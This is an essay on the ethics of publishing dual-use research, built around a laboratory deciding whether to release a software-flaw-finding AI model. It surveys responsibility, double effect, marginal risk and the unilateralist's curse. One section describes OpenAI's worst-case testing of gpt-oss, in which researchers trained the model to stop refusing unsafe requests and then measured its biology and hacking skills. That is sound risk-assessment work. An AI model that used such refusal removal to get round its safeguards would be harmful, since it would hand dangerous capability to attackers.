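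In *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, a collection edited by Rappert and Selgelid (2013), the philosopher Seumas Miller offers a principle that fits these judgements. Under his "no means to harm" principle, one should not foreseeably give other people the means to do great harm if they will do it when they get the chance. The principle applies even if the supplier does not intend the harm. Miller derives it from the more basic duty to do no harm and allows exceptions, such as giving guns to the police so that they can defend themselves and others.

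Miller does not count guns as dual-use technology, because their makers design them to harm. An arms maker therefore cannot say it did not expect somebody to shoot a person with its rifle, and has to rely on its reasons for trusting the buyer. The laboratory with the flaw-finding model, by contrast, can say that it built the model to help maintainers repair software. But if it posts the weights for anyone to download, it cannot say that it had reasons to trust the people who received them.

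Frans van Anraat is a real counterpart to the chemical supplier. Miller mentions that van Anraat, a Dutchman, helped Saddam Hussein's government produce mustard gas. A Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes, although other people used the gas.

The premise that free acts belong to those who do them counts against suppliers, since van Anraat freely chose to sell the chemicals. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, quotes the legal philosopher John Gardner, who holds that each of us must justify or excuse our own actions, including our contributions to what other people do.

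Blomberg goes further and argues that a person can be fully blameworthy for a killing that someone else chooses to commit. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing there is an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge. Omar could resist, but he decides to kill Mouzone and does. In a second version, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with an 80% chance of success. Blomberg considers Stringer fully blameworthy for the killing in both versions, because each time he controls his own behaviour, understands its moral significance and brings about the death in the way he intended and foresaw. Blomberg holds that Omar is fully blameworthy too, and that this does not reduce Stringer's blame.

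Some philosophers reply that Stringer is responsible only for revealing the information. Others accept that he is responsible for Mouzone's death but not for Omar's act of killing. Blomberg sees no substantive disagreement with this second group if they also accept that Stringer is as blameworthy for the death as he would be if he had shot Mouzone himself.

Stringer supplies only true information, as the author of a paper does, but unlike most authors he chooses his audience and wants the crime to happen. Blomberg thinks it plausible that people can also become responsible for another's wrongdoing by contributing to it recklessly or negligently, although they are then less than fully blameworthy. If publishers of dual-use research are to blame for its misuse, they will usually be to blame in this weaker way.

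Harm can also occur without anyone choosing to misuse the work. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. Suppose a hospital technician runs the flaw-finding model on a live network and shuts down the ventilators by mistake. The laboratory may have other defences, but it cannot argue that a criminal chose the harm.

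### Intervening acts in law

In law, an intervening act is something that happens after a person's conduct and breaks the chain of causation between that conduct and a harm. The standard example is another person's free and deliberate act. Blomberg describes an "autonomy doctrine" in Anglo-American criminal law, under which Omar's decision breaks the connection between Stringer and the killing. He knows of no legal system that would hold Stringer liable. He allows that there may be policy reasons for the doctrine, but he rejects a moral version of it. Even when there is an intervening act, courts can convict some people who help a criminal as accomplices, as the Dutch court did with van Anraat.

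Under an exception in negligence law, another person's crime does not relieve a careless defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. In the English case of *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked when he went out for wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The court held the decorator liable because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out. If a theft relieved him of liability, his duty to guard against thieves would have no effect.

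The same moral reasoning applies to developers of open weights, whatever courts decide about them. If publishing a flaw-finding model is careless, that is mainly because criminals are likely to use it, so the laboratory cannot excuse itself by blaming them. However, the exception does not show that publishing is careless. The decorator could have locked the door with almost no effort, while a laboratory that withholds its weights to stop criminals also denies them to maintainers.

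### Double effect and foreseen misuse

A laboratory may reply that it foresaw the thefts but never intended them. The doctrine of double effect gives moral weight to this difference. Suzanne Uniacke, another contributor to Rappert and Selgelid's collection, traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who held that private persons may never kill intentionally but that a person who fends off an attacker may intend only to save his own life, even if he foresees the attacker's death. In its traditional form, the doctrine allows someone to cause a foreseen bad effect under four conditions, which one can apply to publishing the weights:

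1. *The act must be good or at least indifferent in itself.* Publishing software normally is.
2. *The agent must not intend the bad effect.* The laboratory can ask whether it would have achieved its aim if, against expectation, nobody misused the model. If maintainers fixed their software and no gang stole anything, it would have achieved everything it wanted.
3. *The good effect must come from the act and not from the bad effect.* The laboratory meets this condition if maintainers use the weights to find and repair flaws. It does not if it is hoping that a wave of break-ins will frighten hospitals into buying better software.
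4. *The good effect must be important enough to compensate for the bad one.* This is a question of proportion, and the laboratory's good intentions do not answer it.

Uniacke illustrates the conditions with a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. The driver swerves towards a single pedestrian to avoid oncoming traffic and several children. The swerve is permissible because the driver aims to miss the children, and hitting the pedestrian does nothing to achieve that. Swerving towards a pedestrian to save a dog would not be permissible, because the good effect would be too small.

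Uniacke denies that dual-use cases are typical cases of double effect. In a typical case, a driver who swerves to avoid danger knows that she is likely to injure a pedestrian directly, and she cannot avoid the danger without hitting somebody else. A researcher often has no idea how likely misuse is, and any harm will come indirectly, through another person's decision.

However, she sees no reason in principle why the doctrine should not cover harm done through another person, and she compares three examples. In the first, the driver's car will hit the pedestrian only because somebody jostles him into its path. In the second, the Gestapo threatens to torture or kill a hostage unless she reveals where a Jewish family is hiding, and she refuses. In the third, she takes a job as a bartender, knowing that even if she is careful, she will almost certainly serve somebody who then drives drunk and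 may kill someone.

The publisher's position is closest to the bartender's. The bartender helps to bring about the drunk driving by serving the drink, whereas a person who refuses to betray the family gives the Gestapo no means of torturing anybody. Uniacke concludes that a person is responsible for the bad effect of somebody else's action if, when she acts, she can reasonably foresee that effect and provides the means or opportunity for it. Uniacke leaves open whether people can also be responsible in other ways, such as by failing to act.

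"Responsible" here means answerable in Duff's sense and also required to take the harm into account beforehand. Uniacke therefore denies that double effect removes responsibility for unintended effects. Even when an act is permissible, the agent must still try to achieve the good effect without the bad one. The driver should sound her horn, and a laboratory that plans to publish a flaw-finding model should consider warning maintainers first and giving them time to make repairs. Uniacke thinks the laboratory's duty to prevent the harm is stronger than the general duty to prevent other people's wrongdoing, because the laboratory would be supplying the means.

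### Putting a number on the misuser's choice

For philosophers who judge actions only by their outcomes, neither the agent's intention nor the misuser's choice matters in itself. In his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, Thomas Douglas lists three possible reasons for a scientist to depart from this view and give less weight to harm from misuse: she only allows the harm, she does not intend it, and it depends on another agent's wrongdoing.

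Douglas takes no position on whether these reasons are good, but he suggests that one could represent them as weights in a calculation. In one of his examples, a finding has a 50% chance of a good use worth 100 and a 50% chance of a bad use worth –100. The expected value of publishing is 0.5 × 100 – 0.5 × 100 = 0, the same as for not publishing. If the scientist discounts the bad use by a fifth because someone else would have to choose it, the result is 0.5 × 100 – 0.5 × 80 = 10, which favours publishing.

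If a misuser's choice relieved the publisher completely, the harm from misuse would count for nothing in the decision to publish. Any finding with a good use would then be fit to publish, however terrible its likely misuse. It is more plausible to discount the harm slightly, but there is no agreed way to decide by how much. Douglas suggests giving equal weight to equally likely and equally important outcomes unless there is a sound argument for discounting one of them, so a publisher who wants a discount has to argue for it.

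### When failing to foresee misuse is a fault

The philosopher of science Heather Douglas rejects the idea that scientists are exempt from ordinary standards of care. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, she argues that scientists are responsible for the uses they intend and for unintended uses they could readily foresee. A scientist who does not think about plausible bad effects is negligent, and one who recognises them but does nothing is reckless.

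If the laboratory's staff never asked whether criminals might want a program that finds security holes, they were negligent. If a tester raised the problem and the managers published anyway without considering a delay, a warning to maintainers or a restricted release, the managers were reckless. Heather Douglas would still blame the criminals most, because intentions matter, but she thinks scientists may also be blameworthy, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee. She cites the researchers who modelled how gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population) might reach unintended populations. Some of these researchers then pulled back from particular uses.

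Heather Douglas's short definition of recklessness needs a qualification. Suppose a laboratory examines the risk, finds no useful precaution and has excellent reasons to publish. In one sense it has "done nothing" about the risk, but it seems wrong to call it reckless. Recklessness in the ordinary legal sense means knowingly taking an *unjustified* risk. Douglas tells researchers to ask whether the gain in knowledge will be worth the possible downsides, which suggests she would accept the qualification.

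A laboratory can foresee that a gang will use its weights to rob a hospital without knowing which gang or which hospital. Uniacke's bartender does not know which customer will drive home drunk, but over a long career she can be almost certain that one of them will. Similarly, suppose that 10,000 people download the weights and that each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using them for theft. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The laboratory should expect about ten thieves, though it could reasonably have expected no theft if it had given the weights to only one of these people.

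To foresee misuse in the relevant sense, a publisher needs to know what kind of harm is likely and roughly how it could come about. This knowledge can be about the surroundings as well as the research. For example, ransomware gangs have been looking for years for material they can use in attacks. *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists* (Ehni, 2008) compares a publishing scientist to somebody who leaves a pile of stones lying about. This is morally neutral in some settings, but Ehni thinks it may be negligent if people nearby are looking for stones to throw through windows and the scientist should have known it.

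Misuse is harder to foresee when a model can do many things. Anderljung and Hazell warn that assessments before release will not catch everything, particularly with large models that learn from unlabelled data, but they think developers are especially well placed to make them. A laboratory can thus be excused for missing a bizarre misuse of a general chatbot, but not for missing the obvious misuse of a tool built to find flaws.

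Anderljung and Hazell also write that, before a capability leads to harm, the misuser usually has to combine the AI with other resources, carry out the misuse and reach a victim. Somebody who gets the design of a new toxin from a model still has to obtain the ingredients, make the toxin and spread it. A thief with a working exploit for a hospital's software has much less left to do. The more steps remain, the more chances there are for the plan to fail or for others to stop it, and the less reason the publisher has to expect the harm.

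### Complicity and many contributors

If the misuser is the main wrongdoer, the publisher might still be an accomplice. Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. Ehni distinguishes four ways of contributing, from the most involved to the least:

- *direct causality*: consciously contributing to the success of the wrongful act;
- *indirect causality*: causing or encouraging another person to do it;
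- *causality by normative evaluation*: encouraging third parties to be more tolerant of such acts;
- *expressive dissonance*: disagreeing with the moral condemnation of the act.

Ehni considers a scientist who publishes basic research on modifying cells and describes how it could be used to make a bacterium more dangerous. Some months later, somebody carries out an attack obviously based on the article. The scientist has not praised such attacks or made anybody more tolerant of them. Ehni rules out direct causality because the scientist did not consciously contribute to the attack, and he finds that the scientist did not cause or encourage anyone to commit it. He finds only a weak form of indirect causality, because the article supplied one of the necessary conditions for the attack. In his view the scientist bears little responsibility, though even this could justify strict duties when the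 outcome is fatal.

Ehni's reason for excluding direct causality is inadequate for some laboratories. "Consciously" can mean that the scientist wanted to help the attacker or only that she knew she would. Managers who publish after their own experts have told them that gangs will use the weights do not want to help the gangs, but they know that they will probably do so. Their contribution is much more serious than that of someone who thoughtlessly leaves stones lying around.

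A release also has many contributors. One team trains the model, another tests it, managers approve it, and all of them build on earlier papers. On Miller's account of group responsibility, people act jointly when each does a part, relying on the others, toward a shared end, as a team does when it looks for a cure for cancer. If the joint action or its foreseeable outcome is morally significant, the members are jointly responsible for it, other things being equal.

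People who are jointly responsible for an outcome can each be fully responsible for it. Miller imagines five men who each stab a sixth man once and kill him, although no single wound was necessary or sufficient for his death. Each is fully responsible, together with the others. Miller's example of the other extreme is the scientists who worked on the human genome project. Each made a very small contribution over a long period and may have only a minimal share of responsibility for the result.

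The five men in the stabbing share the aim of killing, but a laboratory shares no aim with the gang that downloads its model. By Miller's definition the laboratory and the gang are not acting jointly, so the stabbing does not settle the case of AI research. The members of the laboratory do act jointly when they release the model. Miller says that when other agents intervene before a harm, those who took the original action may be less responsible for the harm, or not responsible at all if it was improbable, far in the future and needed many intervening agents. He adds that in many dual-use cases people are jointly responsible only for failing to take adequate precautions, and not for the harm itself. This description fits a laboratory where every team assumed that another had checked for misuse.

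The bioethicist Williams-Jones, in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, spreads responsibility more widely, over researchers, institutions, funders and governments, but insists that this does not diminish it. He argues that none of them can oversee alone what happens to research once it moves into new settings, so each must ask what risks it can notice and what it can do about them. Sharing responsibility does no good if everyone uses it as a reason to leave the problem to somebody else. Taken with Miller's account, his view suggests that a junior engineer who only cleaned the training data may bear little responsibility, while the person who could have stopped the release and did not look at the test results bears a great deal.

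### What a blameless researcher may still owe

Suppose the laboratory did everything anyone could reasonably ask. It assessed the risks, consulted outsiders, warned maintainers and published for good reasons, but a gang still used its model to rob the hospital. In *Agent regret and the moral responsibility for the misuse of research results*, Heinrichs and Aslan (2025) hold that if everyone involved has predicted and reduced the risks with due diligence, any responsibility they retain for past misuse is to show agent regret. They also note that ethics committees sometimes hand part of their responsibility back to researchers by asking them to assess misuse risks or plan how to reduce them. This draws on the best source of information available to most committees and ensures that researchers at least try to take responsibility, though researchers may find it unsatisfactory.

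The idea of agent regret comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, whose example is a truck driver who accidentally runs over a child. The driver can know he was driving safely and still feel something a bystander would not, because he is the one who killed the child. *Il rincrescimento dell'agente di Bernard Williams* compares this feeling with guilt and remorse, and agrees with Williams that it has a moral significance that neither captures. We usually feel guilt or remorse for what we intentionally did or failed to do, but we can feel agent regret even about the involuntary aspects of our actions.

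Unlike the truck driver, who did not choose to endanger the child, the laboratory knowingly accepted a risk. In this respect it is more like Uniacke's driver, who deliberately swerves towards one person to save several. The truck driver also killed the child himself, while the harm here came through the gang's choice. People can regret harm that someone else does, but the kind of regret described in *Feeling Responsible* depends on a social connection with the wrongdoer. A researcher might feel it if a colleague stole the weights and sold them. A publisher has no such connection with an unknown gang and is tied to the gang's theft only through its own work.

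Heinrichs and Aslan are discussing responsibility for what has already happened. A blameless laboratory can also have duties about what happens next, so it may owe the patients help as well as regret. On Uniacke's view, people have a duty to prevent harm that they have supplied the means for. If gangs are still using the laboratory's model, it would therefore have to do what it can, perhaps by helping hospitals repair the flaws. On Duff's view, people must answer even for innocent accidents, so the patients may fairly ask why the laboratory published. If it replied only that criminals had done the harm, it would be refusing to explain its own part.

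### The misuser's choice in the four options

A misuser's choice gives the victim someone else to blame, usually more severely, and can make the harm harder for the publisher to predict. The publisher is still responsible if misuse of that kind was foreseeable and the release supplied the means. It is less responsible if the misuser had to do much more work or overcome serious precautions, and not responsible at all if nobody in its position could have foreseen the misuse. A publisher with an adequate justification must still answer for the release but is not to blame for it. The flaw-finding laboratory's four options differ on these tests, even leaving aside whether the gang could have obtained the same help elsewhere.

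If the laboratory publishes a paper on its method (a), a gang still has to find the computing power and expertise to build its own model. The laboratory can foresee that somebody may try, but several people must make further choices and succeed at difficult tasks before anyone suffers harm. This reduces the laboratory's responsibility for a theft, unless the paper is so detailed that little work remains.

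If the laboratory publishes the weights (b), it meets both of Uniacke's conditions. It can foresee that some of the thousands of strangers who get them will be thieves, and it gives those thieves a nearly finished tool. Their free choice does not relieve the laboratory of responsibility, just as the thief's did not relieve the decorator. The laboratory has to show that the benefit to maintainers was worth the expected thefts and that it could not have obtained most of that benefit more safely, for example by giving maintainers the list of flaws first.

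When the laboratory gives access to selected defenders (c), it is more like the chemical supplier, because it knows its customers. If it checks them properly and one still deceives it, it bears little or no blame. If it ignores signs that a partner is selling exploits, it is closer to the man who lent the knife. It also has a continuing duty to watch for abuse and cut off any partner responsible, which would be harder to do if it had published the weights.

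If the laboratory tells no one and uses the model privately (d), and a gang finds the flaw on its own, the laboratory has supplied neither means nor opportunity. Uniacke's conditions then give no ground for holding it responsible for the theft, though she does not claim they are the only grounds. The result changes if the laboratory keeps its list of unrepaired flaws on a badly protected server and the gang steals the list. The gang has still acted freely, but the laboratory's poor security gave it the opportunity.

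## Whether it matters that someone else would have published

A laboratory that has published the weights of a flaw-finding model can defend itself by pointing to its competitors as well as by blaming the gang. If a rival was four months away from publishing a similar model, gangs would soon have had such a tool anyway, so the laboratory may feel that it bears little responsibility.

A replaceable publisher makes little difference to how much harm occurs, but it doesn't follow that she isn't responsible for it. How much difference she makes is a factual question, and the answer varies from case to case. The laboratory's defence is weak on the moral question of whether making little difference relieves her of responsibility.

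### Replaceable and still responsible

The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the prisoner in the same way and at the same time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she uses the case against counterfactual accounts of doing and allowing harm. These accounts imply that Franz merely allowed the death, since it would have happened without him. She adds that Hans's readiness to step in does not lessen Franz's wrongdoing.

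In another of her cases, an assassin named Sassan is about to shoot Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, watches from across the street. If Sassan hesitates, Baxter will shoot Victor. Sassan knows this, and knows he could turn his gun on Baxter instead, but he shoots Victor. Bennett's test for doing harm gives the wrong answer here. He replied that we should ask about Victor's death at that exact moment, since most of Sassan's other options would have delayed it. But Sassan would still have killed Victor even if Baxter had been about to fire at the same instant.

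If having a willing replacement were an excuse, wrongdoers could escape responsibility whenever someone else was willing to do the same thing. Two laboratories about to publish similar model weights could each cite the other, and neither would be responsible for publishing them.

However, these cases support weaker conclusions about publishing than about torture. Franz and Sassan intend their victims to die, and what they do is wrong whether or not it adds to the number of deaths. If publishing weights is wrong, by contrast, it is wrong mainly because it makes misuse more likely than it would otherwise have been. A replaceable publisher can therefore argue, as Franz cannot, that her act largely lacked the feature that would have made it wrong. That may be a good justification, but she still has to give it, and other people may check whether it is true. In Duff's terms, she remains answerable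 even if she is not to blame.

### Whether one laboratory's restraint changes anything

Thomas Douglas considers an argument that individual researchers and institutions need not assess how people will use their work. According to this argument, they lack influence because somebody else will soon produce or publish any result they hold back. Douglas says he is not qualified to settle the factual claims behind the argument, but he raises three doubts.

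Douglas's first doubt comes from the bird-flu research that revived the dual-use debate in biology. In January 2012, while people were arguing over whether to publish the two studies in full, the leaders of both research groups, Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, agreed with other scientists to stop any work likely to make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals for 60 days. The moratorium lasted a year, though it was voluntary and any of them could have broken it. Douglas infers that each scientist's decision to keep to it delayed the research by up to a year, and he thinks a delay of months or years could be long enough to prepare regulations or defences.

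The moratorium is good evidence that a small group of specialists can slow a field down if they agree to, but it is less informative about a laboratory whose rivals have promised nothing. OpenAI was closer to that position in February 2019, when it announced that it would not immediately share the weights of its larger GPT-2 language models because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version of GPT-2. The students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that holding the weights back was futile. They had a point about how easy it was, but OpenAI's restraint was futile partly because they published their version.

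Douglas's second doubt is that even a very short delay might matter in the long run. Later discoveries build on earlier ones, so a small delay in one area can cause further delays in others. He mentions this as a possibility and limits it to cases where the later research is also prone to misuse. If the later research is mostly beneficial, the same reasoning counts against delay.

His third doubt applies even if a scientist has no significant influence. Many people think they have reason to reduce their carbon footprint even though their own emissions make no noticeable difference to the climate. Douglas suggests that this is because they have reason not to join a group that together does wrong. A scientist may likewise have reason not to join a group of researchers who together wrongfully enable misuse. This reason applies only if the group does wrong, so it doesn't count against publishing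 in a field whose openness does more good than harm.

### What four months are worth

A replaceable publisher adds only the risk that arises before someone else would have published. As an invented example, suppose that once the weights of the flaw-finding model are public, there is a 3% chance each year of a serious misuse that criminals could not have managed with existing tools. If nobody else would publish such a model for three years, releasing it now adds a chance of about 9%. If a rival would publish in four months, releasing it now adds only the risk of those four months, or 3% × 4/12 = 1%.

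A rival that would publish anyway makes the laboratory's decision less important, but does not by itself favour release, because the rival's weights would help maintainers too. Suppose that maintainers who have the weights prevent 30 serious break-ins a year. The laboratory could take credit for 90 prevented break-ins over three years if it had no rival, but for only ten if it had one, since the maintainers would have prevented the others with the rival's model. The benefit has shrunk to a ninth of what it was, and so has the chance of serious misuse, from 9% to 1%. If preventing 90 break-ins does not justify a 9% chance of serious misuse, preventing ten does not justify a 1% chance.

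The prospect of a rival's release can favour publishing or withholding if that release would differ from the laboratory's. A rival might plan to post its weights without warning anyone, while the laboratory would first give maintainers time to repair the worst flaws. The laboratory would then have a reason to publish first because of its greater care, not merely because it has a rival.

Defenders may also be able to use the four months. If the laboratory publishes now, the chance of serious misuse over the next two years is about 6%. If it waits and the rival publishes in four months, the chance is about 5%. If the laboratory keeps the weights but tells maintainers what it has found, and their repairs reduce the yearly risk from 3% to 2% by the time the rival publishes, the chance falls to about 3.3%. Most of the reduction from 6% comes from the repairs, and the laboratory would lose that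 part if it waited without telling anyone.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard both the likelihood that somebody else will publish the same work and the similar argument that a publication adds only a little to the existing literature. They think a researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. For example, suppose five laboratories can build the flaw-finding model and nobody else will be able to for three years. Each expects one of the others to publish within four months, so each counts only a 1% risk against its own release. If all five held back, they would avoid a risk of about 9%, most of which none of them counted.

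If a laboratory follows their rule and withholds its weights but a rival publishes, it may only have denied maintainers four months of use. The rule is therefore useful for deciding which norms to support, or for a laboratory whose example others are likely to follow, but not for predicting what one release will do. A laboratory that cites a rival's plans to justify publishing should at least say how it knows them and whether it tried to persuade the rival to wait.

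### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A release that makes little difference overall can still help criminals more than it helps maintainers. Shevlane and Dafoe describe what determines which side gains more. Their analysis covers only intentional misuse and protection against it, so someone deciding whether to publish would also have to consider benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress.

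How much publication helps attackers depends largely on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers. It also depends on whether they can use what is published. They may not read or understand a paper, or it may leave out much of what they need. Sometimes they can use defensive research too, for instance by training a text generator to evade a published detector.

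Publication therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use it but not to have done the work themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it shifts with what the researchers release. The idea behind a new method mostly helps highly capable attackers who had nearly found it. Code helps less capable attackers, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

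Defenders, too, may have found the same thing without help. If they had not, how much publication helps them depends on how many more people it brings to work on the problem, whether an effective remedy exists, and how cheaply they can distribute it. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because a programmer can often write a repair within weeks and send it to users automatically. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing the blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium would help defenders even less, because it does not help anyone to build a better bunker.

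Shevlane and Dafoe think much misuse of AI is harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no update can remove. A program might detect artificial voices, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and interrupting innocent ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help misuse more than protection in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than it does when software flaws are published.

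The flaw-finding AI model works on software, so it belongs partly to the field where openness has worked best. But the case for openness there depends on the software's maker getting a warning and time to prepare a repair. A researcher who reports one flaw can provide both, while a laboratory that posts weights capable of finding thousands of flaws provides neither unless it has first run the model itself and passed on the results. The maintainers best able to use the weights may be those at large technology companies, which could have built something similar, while a hospital with old equipment may be unable to install the repair when it comes. Publishing the method, publishing the weights and sharing a list of flaws with maintainers can have quite different effects, and Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing all the available forms of disclosure.

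### Marginal risk

Policy debates about open weights usually discuss replaceability under the name of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and knowledge already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it. One of their own examples was the use of open models to find software flaws:

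1. *Identify the threat.* Individual hackers, small groups or states could use a model to find flaws automatically.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* Attackers had long had other automated tools, and they need only one flaw while defenders must deal with all of them.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Organisations protect their systems in several layers, search for flaws themselves and pay outsiders who report them.
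4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models.
5. *Ask how easily defenders could respond.* They could use the same models to test their software and watch for attacks.
6. *State the assumptions.* The assessment assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. It also assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

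Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent. Anyone could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, some of the models ran on a phone or laptop, and people had already suffered harm. They also examined seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not make the six studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show an increased risk.

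The conclusion about software flaws dates from early 2024, before Forescout found an open-weight model that could exploit them and before Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought the balance might favour attackers, at least in the short term. The six steps are still useful, but anyone using them today will have different evidence at the fourth step and cannot simply repeat the assumptions made at the sixth.

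The result of such an assessment also depends on its baseline. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, though it stresses that this figure is very uncertain. The estimate compares a world with such open models to one without any. The second developer to release one could truthfully report a much smaller marginal risk, because its baseline would already include the first developer's model.

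Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their steps as a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. The steps do not include weighing the added risk against the added benefit or counting what people lose if a developer withholds its model, and they cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to estimate marginal risk before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, but this is a poor measure of what people can do once they have the weights, because they can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise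 and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused one. For biology, they then trained it to solve problems using a web browser, some of which required finding errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 exercises from hacking competitions.

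The altered model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On biology tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level of risk, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

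The hacking exercises hardly improved the model. It scored below o3 throughout, and no model could complete an attack on the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three quarters of them. Somebody searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts in private, but an intruder on a live system would risk discovery.

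Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports only that the release could add new capabilities, which makes the finding sound more alarming than it was.

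The tests could be wrong in either direction. The researchers did not give rival open models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But their training data was limited and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and a determined attacker might have used better tools. OpenAI was also testing a model it hoped to release. Even if the results were accurate, they compare one model with its rivals in 2025 and cannot show that releasing a much stronger model today would add little.

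Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Otherwise, a series of releases could gradually bring open models to a dangerous level without any single large step. If ten successive releases each scored two points higher than the previous best open model on a test of dangerous skills, every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little, but the best open model would score 20 points higher than before the first release.

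### How far open models lag behind closed ones

For a developer with one of the most capable closed models, the gap between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how soon others would make a similar capability public. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated this gap at between six months and a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* (June 2026) both repeat the estimate. The gap may be smaller in some areas. On many reasoning benchmarks, an open model that DeepSeek released in December 2025 did better than OpenAI's GPT-5 and about as well as Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

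At the invented rate of 3% a year, a developer that published the weights of a leading closed model six months to a year early would add a risk of about 1.5% to 3%. A developer whose model only matched the best open model would add very little. The calculation would be rough even with a real rate, because the gap between open and closed models may be wider or narrower for a dangerous skill than for general ability.

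The gap between closed and open models also depends partly on what developers choose to release, and it would widen if the companies behind the best open models began to withhold them. A closed developer may reasonably treat the gap as something its rivals determine. But the developers of open models cannot all cite the short gap as a reason why their own releases make no difference, because it stays short only if they keep publishing.

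### The unilateralist's curse

Besides asking what happens if a rival publishes, the laboratory should ask what it means if its rivals have decided not to. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Even if all the members care only about the common good, the step is too likely to happen, because the member with the most favourable opinion of it decides for everyone. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

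Suppose several laboratories have the same flaw-finding model. None of them knows the true value of releasing the weights, so each estimates it. The estimates are right on average, but each has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each laboratory releases the weights if its own estimate is above zero.

If the true value is −1, a laboratory releases by mistake when its error is greater than +1. The probability of this is about 16%, so the probability that it correctly withholds is about 84.1%. For *N* laboratories with independent errors, the probability that at least one releases is therefore 1 − 0.841^*N*. The table shows the results for this and two other true values.

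| True value of release | One laboratory | Five laboratories | Ten laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| +1 | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With five laboratories, a good release is already almost certain, so adding five more mainly increases the chance of a bad one. The problem is worse when nobody can undo the release, as with published weights.

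Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed the benefit of undermining nuclear secrecy outweighed the harm of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong, but the secret came out because one party disagreed with the four governments that had kept it.

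The curse also affects joint efforts that any member can spoil, such as the H5N1 moratorium, which a single researcher could have ended by going back to work.

### What the curse requires of a laboratory

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, until the group as a whole is no longer biased towards acting. They describe three ways to do this.

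The laboratories might resolve their disagreement by sharing and discussing their evidence. But sharing it may be impossible, because a laboratory that explains to its rivals why its model is dangerous may have to reveal the information it is deciding whether to disclose.

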